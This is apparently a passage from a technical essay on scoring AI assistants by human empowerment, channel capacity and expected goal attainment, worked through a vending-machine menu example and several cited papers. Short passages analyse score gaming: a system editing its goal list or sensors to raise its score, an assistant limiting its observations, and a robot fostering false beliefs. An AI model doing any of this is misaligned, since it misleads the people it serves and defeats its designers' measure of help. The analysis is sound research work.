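The chain held for all 50,000 menus. On average, capacity was 0.585 bits, goal revelation was 0.497 bits, and the floor was 0.274 bits. This modest amount of information goes with a substantial gain in attainment. For menus drawn this way, average expected attainment is about 0.47, whereas an outcome chosen without regard to the human's goal would match that goal only one time in five.

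Misfires were the main reason that outcomes failed to reveal goals. They left an average of 1.687 of the 2.32 bits of uncertainty unresolved, compared with 0.138 bits for goals that shared a best action. Goals shared a best action on 33.1 per cent of the menus.

The same menu scored highest on both capacity and goal revelation in 57.8 per cent of environments, and on both goal revelation and the floor in 41.8 per cent. Two unrelated scores would agree on the best of 50 menus only 2 per cent of the time, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' comparison to a coin flip understates the agreement. The disagreements were also usually small. The menu with the highest floor ranked at the 96.4th percentile for goal revelation on average, and the menu with the highest goal revelation ranked at the 98.3rd percentile for capacity.

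For an assistant, the comparison between capacity and the floor matters more. The paper doesn't report how often the two agree on the best menu, but their rank correlation of 0.581 was the lowest of the three pairs. The rank correlation between capacity and goal revelation also fell as the menus grew, from 0.863 with four actions and three outcomes to 0.700 with twelve actions and eight outcomes.

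Ruiz-Serra and colleagues caution that their set-up favours agreement. Every outcome is a goal, so a menu can't gain capacity from something like the toggle board. The human always knows which action is best, so nothing corresponds to the swapped wires. Adding either one could reduce the agreement to zero.

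## Where the weights on goals come from

The usual complaint about averaging over goals is that somebody has to choose the prior. Even equal weights aren't neutral, because the result depends on how the designer divides up the outcomes. Capacity has no prior, but it avoids only part of this problem.

### Seven goals instead of three

Suppose the running example is a vending machine, where outcome 1 is tea, outcome 2 is coffee and outcome 3 is soup. Tea and coffee each come plain, with milk or with sugar. A designer who lists these variants separately has seven goals: three teas, three coffees and soup.

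Menu A reaches six of the seven goals for certain, so its expected attainment under a uniform prior is 6/7, or about 0.857. Menu B still reaches each goal with probability 0.8, because the person gets what they want whenever the machine delivers the right product. Menu A is now better, although the machine is the same and nobody has learned anything about the person. The longer list has cut the probability of soup from 1/3 to 1/7, below the 0.2 at which the ranking changes. With two variants of each drink, the menus would tie at 0.8.

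| | Expected attainment, A | Expected attainment, B | Capacity, A | Capacity, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes | 0.667 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.663 |
| Three variants of tea and coffee, chosen by the human | 0.857 | 0.8 | 2.585 | 1.885 |
| Three variants of tea and coffee, chosen by chance | 0.286 | 0.343 | 1 | 0.663 |
| Two variants of soup, chosen by the human | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.078 |

The third row describes a machine that serves drinks in a red, green or blue cup at random. Capacity doesn't change, because the colour *V* carries no information about the person's action once the drink is known:

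I(A; S′, V) = I(A; S′) + I(A; V | S′), and the last term is zero

This is a fair point in favour of capacity, but the uniform prior passes nearly the same test. A person who wants tea in a red cup gets it a third as often as a person who just wants tea, but there are now three such goals, so the total stays the same. Dividing by seven instead of three therefore lowers both menus' averages by the same factor and doesn't change their order.

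Splitting an option into versions the person can choose between affects both scores. In the last row, the person can take soup with or without bread, and that alone puts Menu B ahead on capacity. A designer who wanted Menu B installed could therefore make it win under either score by splitting the soup option in this way.

Unlike capacity, an explicit prior lets the designer keep the old weights when the list gets longer. If tea has probability 1/3, its three variants share that third, and expected attainment stays the same however finely the drinks are divided. The designer still has to justify the original thirds, and indifference can't do that, since it would equally justify sevenths on the longer list. But how likely someone is to want soup depends on the person, not on whether the menu lists drinks with and without milk separately.

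The variance scaling that Ji and colleagues use is a similar safeguard for a prior on rewards. In their example, every skill divides its time between the parts of a divided state in the same proportion, as with the random cups. The safeguard doesn't work for variants that the person can choose. Menu B has the higher expected return with three outcomes, but if the person can choose between three teas and three coffees, each with a baseline weight of 1/9 and its own independent reward, the expected return is about 3.80 on Menu A and 3.22 on Menu B. Giving each variant an independent reward means assuming that tea with milk and tea with sugar differ in value as much as tea and coffee do. A designer who doesn't believe this has to correlate the rewards, which is another judgement about what people want.

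### How much each goal counts

A prior gives the probability of each goal, but the average also needs a value for attaining it. Heitzig and Potham point out that attainment probabilities have a natural range from 0 to 1. This avoids two problems with adding up utilities: the same preferences fit many utility functions, and a "utility monster" with unbounded utility can outweigh everyone else. But it also makes every goal count the same once attained. In an earlier example, tripling the importance of outcome 3 reversed the choice of menu, and a score that caps every goal at 1 would not reflect this.

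If goals allow for second-best results, the usual way to put them on a common scale is min–max normalisation:

normalised value = (value − worst value) / (best value − worst value)

The scale then depends on which outcomes are on the list. Someone who rates tea 10, coffee 8 and hot water 0 gets normalised values of 1, 0.8 and 0. If the designer deletes hot water, coffee drops to 0, and getting coffee instead of tea becomes five times as bad. *Robust Sparse Voting* (2022) proves a related result about elections in which each voter scores only some of the options. Under assumptions it presents as reasonable, a rule that normalises each voter's scores separately and then combines them option by option can go wrong even when the voters don't disagree.

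The defences of normalisation mostly concern groups. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) collects several, including that it stops people from gaining influence by exaggerating their scores. That argument has little force here, because one person's possible goals don't compete by reporting scores. Another defence, that a normalised utility can measure how certain someone is to like an outcome, applies more easily to one person. The paper also cites the economist Lionel Robbins's 1935 objection to comparing utilities between people. This objection is also weaker for one person, who can often say whether missing a fire alarm would be worse than missing a cup of tea.

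One could instead scale each goal so that its values have the same variance across outcomes. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord argued for this in 2020. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) summarises their result that, under fairly strong assumptions of ignorance, this scaling gives all parties an equal chance of changing which option wins, but objects that one party can then expect to lose from the compromise. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) applies the scaling to an agent that is unsure which ethical theory is right, and finds a case where the scaling violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that an unchosen option shouldn't affect the choice between the others.

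Scaling goals to equal variance doesn't stop their weights from depending on how outcomes are described either. The goals of getting tea and getting soup have the same variance when there are three outcomes. If the description instead lists seven outcomes, three of which count as tea and one as soup, the goals' standard deviations are 0.495 and 0.350. Equalising these makes soup count √2 times as much as tea. If the three original goals remain equally likely, soup's share of the total weight rises from 0.33 to 0.41, whereas listing the variants as separate goals lowered it to 0.14.

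Probably no formula can settle what the weights should be. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) discusses trade-offs between competing ethical objectives, such as total and average wellbeing, and argues that more elaborate methods, including an imagined parliament of theories, still contain a version of the exchange-rate problem. For a vending machine, the sensible course is to ask people how much the soup matters to them.

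### Indifference, frequencies and behaviour

A designer who knows nothing about what people want may have no basis for weighting some goals above others, but designers rarely know so little. Heitzig and Potham expect them to derive the list of goals from what language models have learned about human goals. A model that can list common goals should also have some information about how common they are. The neutrality axiom requires the robot to ignore that information, which is hard to defend if a handful of goals account for most of what people do.

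Population frequencies are a reasonable forecast of what a stranger wants. Suppose 100 of a machine's 1,000 users want soup. Menu A serves 900 people and Menu B serves 800 on average, so the frequencies favour Menu A. But under Menu A, the 100 people who want soup never get it. Whether that is acceptable depends on fairness between people, which an average doesn't measure. An assistant that can give different people different panels can do better by finding out who wants soup.

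Sales records are a poor source for these frequencies because they also depend on which panel was installed. On Menu A, nobody buys soup. An assistant that counts purchases will conclude that nobody wants soup and keep the panel that prevents people from buying it.

Inference from behaviour can avoid this mistake if the assistant has a model of what people do when they can't get what they want. Suppose people who want soup always press button 1 on Menu A. An assistant that starts from a uniform prior and sees someone press button 1 can rule out coffee, which leaves tea and soup at 1/2 each. A thousand more presses don't change these probabilities. Menu A's expected attainment is then 0.5, so the assistant should install Menu B. Counting purchases gives soup a weight of zero, while inference from the same records raises its weight from 1/3 to 1/2.

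This is also a small example of a goal that the assistant can't identify from behaviour, however much it observes. A ranking of menus wouldn't determine the weights either, since under Kreps's theorem many different lists of tastes can represent the same ranking.

### Goals that the system can change

A system that is allowed to revise its list of goals can raise its score without helping anyone. If it deletes soup from the list, Menu A's expected attainment rises from 0.667 to 1. Under individual power with ζ = 1, the deletion leaves Menu A at 1 bit but lowers Menu B from 1.263 to 0.678 bits, so Menu A scores higher on that measure too. A system that maximises capacity has no list to edit, but if it chooses what its sensors record, it can add 1.585 bits to Menu A's capacity by starting to record the milk and sugar.

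None of this requires an intent to cheat. Heitzig and Potham trace the risk to ordinary parts of development, namely how engineers train the world model, how much detail they give it, and which goals they include. They also note that a system acting on its predictions will sometimes change what it predicted. For example, a machine that stops offering soup because few people want it may lead its users to stop wanting soup. Heitzig and Potham suggest counterfactual queries as a possible remedy and call for independent testing of the whole approach.

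A simple precaution is to fix the weights before the system acts and give it no way to change them. An assistant that talks a soup lover into preferring tea then gains nothing, because soup keeps its old weight. The drawback is that if the person really does come to prefer tea, the assistant will still plan for soup.

### Updating the weights

Assistance games let the weights change with evidence. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016) defines such a game between a human and a robot that receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ that only the human observes, and both players know a prior over its values. The value of a state is the expected sum of discounted rewards under that prior.

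Like expected attainment, this is an average over goals, but the robot can learn while it is still acting. Both players get the same reward, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot to learn, and the designer needn't add teaching or learning as a separate objective.

Menu A gives a person who wants soup an easy way to teach the robot. Tea drinkers always press button 1 and coffee drinkers always press button 2, so a person who presses both in turn shows that they want neither. They lose nothing by doing this, because they couldn't get soup anyway. A robot that understands the signal will install Menu B. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found such teaching in their solutions to larger games, where the robot interpreted it as teaching and achieved more for the human. Because the human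 knows everything relevant, they were able to reduce the computation by an exponential factor. They also dropped the assumption that the human acts rationally.

Capacity doesn't use a person's choices as evidence about their goals. Watching someone press button 1 may correct the robot's estimate of how often the button misfires, and so change the table P(s | a). But if the table is already right, capacity stays the same whatever the person does. A robot that maximises capacity would leave Menu A installed however often the person pressed both of its buttons. Wrong inferences about goals therefore can't distort the score, but correct ones can't improve it either.

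Learning weakens the objection that the prior is arbitrary, because two robots with different priors will often reach similar beliefs about a person's goal if they watch that person for long enough. But evidence can't raise a probability that starts at zero. If a robot's prior rules out wanting soup, the robot will never infer that someone wants it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also treat θ as static, although people change their minds.

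### Between an empowering robot and an assistant

Heitzig and Potham's robot doesn't infer goals, because goals change and behaviour may not identify them. These are good reasons to be cautious about any single inference, but not to ignore behaviour altogether.

Heitzig and Potham themselves propose a middle ground. The robot starts with no knowledge of the person's goals and forms beliefs by Bayesian updating. Individual power then weights each goal by its current probability b(g), replacing the plain sum with

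Σ b(g) · C(s, g)^ζ

A designer could move between "a purely empowering agent" and "a pure assistant" by adjusting how fast the robot learns and unlearns. The paper leaves this as an idea to explore and doesn't work out a case.

The running example shows what the rate does. Suppose someone with Menu B presses button 1, and everybody presses the button for what they want. Let the robot move its beliefs a fraction λ of the way from the uniform prior to certainty that the person wants tea. Soup then keeps a probability of (1 − λ)/3. At ζ = 1, the robot keeps Menu B if λ is below 0.4 and switches to Menu A if it is higher. (At ζ = 2 it prefers Menu A even at λ = 0, so the learning rate makes no difference.)

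The best value of λ depends partly on how long goals last, which a designer can estimate from data. If there is a 70 per cent chance that the person will want the same thing next time, and otherwise their goal is a fresh draw from the uniform prior, the correct probabilities are those for λ = 0.7. λ should be close to 1 for someone who drinks tea every morning, and close to 0 for a shared machine whose next user is a stranger. A fixed prior is therefore the right choice when what the robot sees now gives no information about the goal that will matter later.

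Heitzig and Potham also mention using power as a constraint. The robot would help its current user, perhaps through an assistance game, but only in ways that don't reduce aggregate human power in the long run. For one person and one press, this would stop the robot from replacing a tea drinker's Menu B with Menu A at ζ = 1, because individual power would fall. At ζ = 2, that power would rise, so the robot could make the switch.

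### Goal-directed empowerment

Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, reverse the roles of the goal and the options. They maximise capacity, subject to a minimum level of performance on a known goal:

max over p(a) of I(A; S′), subject to Σ p(a) · Q(a) ≥ the required level

Catenacci Volpi and Polani calculate the maximum by changing one step of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. They add μ · Q(a) to the exponent that reweights each action, where Q(a) is the expected return of action *a* for the current goal. At μ = 0 the result is ordinary empowerment, and a larger μ puts more weight on the goal.

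If the goal is tea and the required probability of getting it is 0.5, goal-directed empowerment is 1 bit on Menu A and 0.578 bits on Menu B. If the required probability is 0.8, it drops to 0.722 bits on Menu A and to zero on Menu B, where the person must press button 1 every time. If the goal is soup, Menu A is ruled out because it can't meet any required probability above zero. The constraint corrects the worst error in using capacity to rate Menu A, but only when the person's goal is already known.

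Catenacci Volpi and Polani tested agents that kept their options open on the way to a goal. In one grid world, the shortest route ran through a narrow tunnel, where an agent has few options. At μ = 0.03 the agent stopped at the entrance, at μ = 0.04 it stopped one cell inside, and at μ = 0.17 it went through and reached the goal. In another grid world, an agent with two possible destinations took a route that served both and chose between them only when it had to.

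Another experiment moved the goal to a random cell after the agent had taken five to eight steps. By then, the goal-directed agent had taken a longer route around a tunnel, while an agent following the optimal policy for the original goal had entered the tunnel. Over 10,000 simulations, the goal-directed agent did no worse after the move, and perhaps slightly better. This is weak support for keeping options open, because the comparison starts when the goal moves and so leaves out the extra steps of the detour. The other agent's policy was also optimal only for a goal that never moved. A stronger test would compare the goal-directed agent with one that knew the goal might move to any cell and maximised its expected return over those possibilities.

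Such an agent would need a probability for the jump and a prior over the new locations. Goal-directed empowerment replaces both with μ, which Catenacci Volpi and Polani interpret as if it expressed how strongly the agent believes that its current goal is the real one. But μ is also an exchange rate between bits and reward. A designer can estimate from past behaviour how often goals change, but to set μ they must also decide how much reward a bit is worth.

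## Whether to assume an ideal human or the actual one

An assistant that has settled on a list of goals and their weights still has to judge how well the person will use the menu. Capacity is a maximum over all input distributions, which assumes the person could follow any of them without error. Expected attainment, in the form used so far, assumes people always pick the best action for their goal. Someone who is tired or new to the controls may not meet either assumption.

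Expected attainment is easy to adapt. The assistant replaces the best action with a prediction, π(a | g), of how often someone with goal *g* takes each action:

expected attainment with mistakes = Σ p(g) Σ π(a | g) · V(a, g)

Individual power already relies on a prediction of this kind. Capacity has no place for one, because its input distribution isn't a forecast.

Mistakes can change which menu is better. Suppose the person is equally likely to want any of the three outcomes and is noisily rational, with action probabilities proportional to exp(β × value) as before. At β = 3, someone who wants outcome 1 presses the right button 95 per cent of the time on Menu A but only 80 per cent of the time on Menu B. The rate is lower on Menu B because it has two wrong buttons instead of one, and because its buttons can misfire, which makes the right button only 0.7 better than the wrong ones.

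| Expected attainment, uniform prior | Menu A | Menu B |
|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 0.667 | 0.8 |
| β = 3 | 0.635 | 0.662 |
| β = 2 | 0.587 | 0.569 |
| β = 1 | 0.487 | 0.451 |

The order changes at a β of about 2.4, where the person presses the wrong button on Menu A about one time in twelve. But if the person instead presses a random wrong button at a fixed rate, the same on both panels, Menu B stays ahead at every rate.

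The capacities remain 1 bit and 0.663 bits throughout. Effective empowerment doesn't change either, although it uses the person's actual behaviour. The three goals are equally likely, so the person presses all the buttons on a panel equally often whatever β is, and mutual information depends on the button they pressed, not the one they meant to press. Dropping the maximum is therefore not enough to make a score sensitive to mistakes.

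### How many options to offer

Heitzig and Potham use the same model of mistakes to work out how long a menu should be. Their robot chooses a number *k*, and the human then picks one of *k* actions. Each action leads to its own outcome for certain, and each outcome is a possible goal. The wanted outcome is worth 1 and the others are worth 0, so the probability of picking the right action is

c = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

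All *k* goals have this capability, so individual power is log₂(k · c^ζ). To find the best *k*, take the natural logarithm of k · c^ζ and differentiate with respect to *k*:

1/k − ζ/(e^β + k − 1) = 0

The first term is the gain from having one more goal within reach. The second is the loss from making every other goal harder to pick correctly. They balance when e^β + k − 1 = ζk, which gives

k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

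At β = 3, the person picks the right option about 20 times as often as any particular wrong one. With ζ = 2, the best menu then has about 19 options.

At ζ = 1 there is no best number. The derivative becomes 1/k − 1/(e^β + k − 1), which is positive for every *k* as long as β is above zero. As *k* grows, the sum of the attainment probabilities keeps rising towards e^β, about 20 goals, without reaching it. Mistakes therefore limit the menu only when combined with the preference for reliability that puts ζ above 1.

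| Options, β = 3 | Chance of success | Individual power, ζ = 1 | Individual power, ζ = 2 | Capacity from the press | Capacity from the intended option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.834 | 2.06 | 1.80 | 2.32 | 1.34 |
| 9 | 0.715 | 2.69 | 2.20 | 3.17 | 1.45 |
| 19 | 0.527 | 3.32 | 2.40 | 4.25 | 1.28 |
| 50 | 0.291 | 3.86 | 2.08 | 5.64 | 0.79 |

At β = 3, a person facing 19 options gets the wrong thing almost half the time, although Heitzig and Potham present the robot as one that avoids overwhelming people. At the best *k*, the chance of success is roughly (ζ − 1)/ζ, so with ζ = 2 it stays close to one half however careful the person is. A designer who wanted people to succeed nine times in ten would need a ζ of about 7, which would leave three options at β = 3.

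The rule gives very unreliable people no choice. At ζ = 2, anyone who picks the right one of two options less than 71 per cent of the time gets a menu with one option. They might have improved with practice, which a fixed β does not account for. Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016) similarly argue in *Variational Intrinsic Control* that an artificial agent should head for the states where it will have the most control after learning, not those where its present abilities give it the most.

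The formula also applies only to a flat list. Suppose a hundred options are sorted into ten groups of ten, and the person, still with β = 3, picks a group and then an option. Choosing the right group gives only a 69 per cent chance of success, which makes the first choice noisier than the second. But the overall chance of success is 0.32, against 0.17 for a flat list of a hundred. If we ignore the extra delay, individual power at ζ = 2 is 3.39 bits, which is more than any flat list achieves.

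Averaging over goals can limit the menu without a preference for reliability, provided the prior is uneven. Let F be the total probability of the goals that the menu already serves. Adding an option for another goal then raises expected attainment only if that goal's probability is greater than

F/(e^β + k − 1)

Under a uniform prior, every new option passes this test. But if the most common goal has probability 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8 and so on, the best menu at β = 3 has four options and an expected attainment of 0.816. A fifth option would lower the expected attainment to 0.808. This seems a more natural reason to keep a menu short, since most people don't want the fifth option and some will choose it by accident. The reason doesn't apply to Heitzig and Potham's robot, because their neutrality axiom gives rare and common goals the same weight.

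Their objection that a robot maximising capacity would offer as many options as possible holds if the input is the button the person presses. A designer could instead take the input to be the option the person *meant* to choose, so that mistakes become part of the noise. Capacity is then highest at nine options and falls after that, as the last column of the table shows. But this approach needs the same model of behaviour as individual power, so capacity loses the advantage of not having to predict what people do.

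### Asking for confirmation

Heitzig and Potham's other result about mistakes concerns a robot that takes orders. The human wants the robot to do A or B. The robot commits in advance to act only after the human has given an order and confirmed it k − 1 times. Each of these *k* answers is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others. A round can end in three ways:

- All *k* answers are right, with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ, and the robot does what the human wants.
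- All *k* answers are wrong, with probability εᵏ, and the robot does the other thing.
- The answers disagree, and the human starts again.

Every round takes *k* steps, and γ is the discount for each step of delay. The capability for either goal is the discounted probability of eventually getting the right result. Adding up the possible numbers of failed rounds gives

C = γᵏ(1 − ε)ᵏ / (1 − γᵏ[1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ − εᵏ])

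With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, C is 0.891 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks once and 0.958 if it asks twice. Asking once raises the chance that the robot does the right thing from 90 to 98.8 per cent. A second request would raise it to 99.9 per cent, but that isn't worth the delay.

A higher error rate justifies more questions only up to a point. At γ = 0.99, the robot should obey at once if the error rate is 1 per cent and ask twice if it is 30 per cent. At 49 per cent it should again obey at once, because the answers are almost random and asking for more mainly wastes time.

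This result doesn't depend on ζ, unlike the limit on menu size. Both goals have the same capability, so the same *k* is best for both. A robot that averages over A and B would therefore ask equally often under any prior.

Heitzig and Potham add that a robot maximising a discounted version of capacity would obey right away. Here too, the designer could measure capacity from the intended order instead of the spoken one. By that measure, asking once raises capacity from 0.531 to 0.905 bits if delay is ignored.

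The model covers slips but not misunderstandings. A person who thinks that A is the name for B will confirm the wrong order every time, and the questions will only slow them down. Even then, Heitzig and Potham point out that asking has an advantage if the action is irreversible, because waiting lets the person keep control of the decision for longer.

People also need to know what their actions will do. Heitzig and Potham prove that a robot maximising human power does at least as well if it commits in advance to the behaviour it would have chosen anyway, because the human can then plan around what the robot will do instead of guessing. The proof assumes one rational human whose goals don't concern the commitment. Capacity leaves out people's beliefs, so it gives a robot no reason to make such a commitment. But a score that depends on beliefs can also reward deception. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge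 that their robot might give people false beliefs about one another when accurate beliefs would make their goals harder to reach.

### Learned and fixed distributions over skills

Researchers who train artificial agents to learn skills without a reward face a related choice. They can maximise over the distribution of skills, as the definition of capacity requires, or fix the distribution and improve only the skills.

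Gregor and colleagues took the first approach in their general method. The agent picks a skill and follows it until it ends, then an inference network predicts the skill from the final state. The agent's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct skill, minus the logarithm of the probability of picking that skill. On average, this reward is a lower bound on the mutual information between skill and final state. The method also makes the agent more likely to pick skills that earned a high reward. Gregor and colleagues note that the distribution over skills can instead stay fixed, as it did in their first test, where an agent with 30 equally likely skills learned to reach different parts of a grid.

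Another of their tests concerns what the ideal user may respond to. Its grid contains a square laid out like a chessboard, where only left and right moves are safe on half the cells and only up and down moves are safe on the other half. A wrong move sends the agent to a trap that it rarely escapes. Safe moves sometimes fail and leave the agent where it was, so an agent that fixes a sequence of moves in advance soon loses track of which kind of cell it is on. Capacity over fixed sequences is therefore low in the square, and it falls as the sequences get longer. An agent that checks its position before each move can cross safely, and Gregor and colleagues' agent learned to reach different places there. The maximum can therefore also underrate people if it is taken over plans that they have to follow without checking where they are.

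*Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) fixed the distribution over skills as uniform. Its method, DIAYN, also differs from Variational Intrinsic Control in that its inference network uses every state along the way instead of only the last one, and each skill gets a bonus for acting as randomly as possible while remaining recognisable.

Eysenbach and colleagues fixed the distribution over skills because learning it can create a feedback loop. The agent picks the more distinctive skills more often, so only those skills get enough practice to improve. They call this the "Matthew Effect", a term the sociologist Robert Merton used for how recognition in science goes to those who already have it.

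"Diversity Is All You Need" reports evidence from simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pendulum and driving a car up a hill, in which the agent has 50 skills. It measures the effective number of skills, which is *e* raised to the entropy of the skill distribution in nats. This number is 50 if the distribution is uniform and 1 if the agent always picks the same skill. When the agent was allowed to learn the distribution, the effective number fell by a factor of about ten, with three random seeds run for each task. The comparison used the paper's own version of Variational Intrinsic Control, made by letting DIAYN learn its distribution, so it isolates that choice but doesn't test the original system.

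A drop in the number of skills isn't necessarily a loss, since the distribution that achieves capacity may give many of them zero probability. But an effective number of 5 limits mutual information to 2.3 bits, while 50 equally likely skills could carry 5.6 bits if they were all distinguishable. Eysenbach and colleagues also report that, over 600 tasks in which the agent had to imitate a recorded behaviour, agents with a learned distribution imitated it less closely than DIAYN did. Other runs of the same algorithm had produced the recordings, which may have favoured DIAYN.

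The collapse happens because the agent is still learning its skills, not because it maximises over the distribution. Eysenbach and colleagues' rule for updating the distribution is the Blahut–Arimoto step with the network's guesses in place of exact probabilities. That step is safe when the options are fixed, because an option works equally well however rarely it is chosen. But a skill that the agent is still learning gets worse training when the agent picks it less, so the update changes the skills it is supposed to measure.

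### Why a human can't relabel the buttons

Ji and colleagues prove that fixing the distribution does not lower the score for an agent that can decide what its skills do, even though the best distribution is often uneven. In the example of the lamp with the faulty switch, the agent reaches capacity by leaving the switch alone 60 per cent of the time and pressing it 40 per cent of the time. If it has five equally likely skills, it can make three of them leave the switch alone and two press it. The actions then have the right frequencies, and the choice of skill carries the full 0.322 bits about the lamp, because it affects the lamp only through the action.

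With a finite number of skills, an agent can produce only some frequencies exactly. Ji and colleagues use a continuous range of skills, which makes every distribution available. The uniform distribution then loses nothing, and they use "effective empowerment" to mean the information under that distribution.

A person using the lamp's switch, by contrast, has only two actions and can't divide them into five interchangeable ones. Using both equally often gives slightly less than capacity. Their behaviour also follows from what they want. If they want light 95 times out of 100 and press the switch each time they do, effective empowerment is only 0.048 bits. To reach capacity, they would have to leave the lamp off much more often than they want to.

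Labels also matter to a person but not to an agent learning skills, for which either skill 4 or skill 5 could turn on the light. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that relabelling is a harmless symmetry in skill discovery, unlike in their example of the swapped wires. An assistant that reassigned buttons to even out their use could raise the information but ruin the panel for the person using it. The lemma therefore doesn't justify scoring a human's menu as if they pressed every button equally often.

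### Assistants that drop the maximum

The practical reason for dropping the maximum is that it's hard to estimate. Ji and colleagues know of no method that maximises capacity in large continuous environments, but many methods maximise effective empowerment, which an assistant can estimate from recordings of what people do.

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues' *AvE*, the earlier assistant that moved blocks in a grid, simulated random behaviour and measured how widely the final states varied, according to Myers and colleagues' *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. It used neither the maximum nor the human's actual behaviour. Variance depends on distance, so two rooms five metres apart count for more than a thousand marks within a millimetre. But variance also goes up when the environment moves things at random, even if the human has no influence.

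Myers and colleagues themselves estimate effective empowerment from behaviour. Their assistant learns two scores for how likely a later state is, one that takes the human's current action into account and one that doesn't. The assistant's reward is the difference between the two scores, and its average is the information that the action carries about the later state. On Menu B with all three buttons in equal use, a press that produces its own outcome gives a reward of log₂(0.8/0.333), or 1.263 bits, and a misfire gives −1.737 bits. The average is 0.663 bits, as before.

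They explain the method with the geometry of capacity, which doesn't quite fit. In one remark, they equate mutual information with the divergence between the average outcome distribution and the furthest one the human can bring about. The two are equal only when the input distribution achieves capacity. If someone presses button 1 on Menu A nine times in ten, the rarely used button's outcome distribution diverges from the average by 3.32 bits, but the mutual information is 0.469 bits. Training on effective empowerment therefore rewards the assistant for the influence people exert, not for expanding the outcomes they could reach.

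Myers and colleagues first tested their assistant with a simulated human in the block world from *AvE*. The original version had two blocks, and they added versions with five, seven and ten. With two blocks, their assistant and *AvE* ended up with similar rewards, although theirs learned more slowly. In the harder versions, theirs did much better, and *AvE* did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Two other baselines also failed on all but the easiest version. One inferred the human's goal with access to a model of the world, and the other inferred the reward.

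They then used Overcooked, a video game in which two players prepare dishes in a shared kitchen. A program trained to copy recorded play stood in for the human. The table gives the average rewards.

| Kitchen layout | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | *AvE* | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
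| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

The assistant that maximised effective empowerment did best in all three kitchens. In one recorded case, it waited until the human had put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, although a second pot was nearly full. It followed the human's lead, as one would hope of an assistant whose score rewards the effects of the human's own actions.

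Outperforming the reward-inference assistant is less impressive than it looks, because that assistant barely beat the random one in the first kitchen, was about level with it in the second and did much worse in the third. This version of reward inference worked badly in Overcooked, so the comparison provides little evidence about assistants that infer goals well. The poor results for *AvE* likewise reflect its approximation and don't show that maximising true capacity would fail.

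The tests leave out most of what makes real people hard to help. Myers and colleagues acknowledge that real people may behave differently from simulated ones, and that their assistant has to observe the human's actions and learn by trial and error. A person would have to put up with those errors. If the assistant can limit what it observes, it may also raise its reward without helping anyone.

Their formula also covers only one person. An assistant that raises one cook's effective empowerment has no reason to leave a second cook's options alone, unless the designer adds a term for them. Heitzig and Potham combine several people's individual power into

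−log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ · power of each person)

where ξ (xi) is a positive number that sets the aversion to inequality. Suppose two people have 1 bit each and ξ = 1. The terms in the sum are 1/2 and 1/2, so the total is 0. If one person drops to zero bits, their term alone becomes 1, and no gain for the other can bring the total back above 0. The same device would work with effective empowerment or with the logarithm of expected attainment, because it operates on finished scores.

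None of the baselines in these experiments averages over a fixed prior on goals. The goal-inference baseline comes closest, but it updates its estimate of the goal as it observes the human. The comparison would have to use the block world, because everyone in Overcooked wants to serve dishes. With every square an equally likely goal, an assistant could calculate how often the simulated human reaches each square, mistakes included, and move blocks to raise the average. Adding blocks that the human can push but that don't obstruct any goal would then test whether effective empowerment rewards influence that the human doesn't need.
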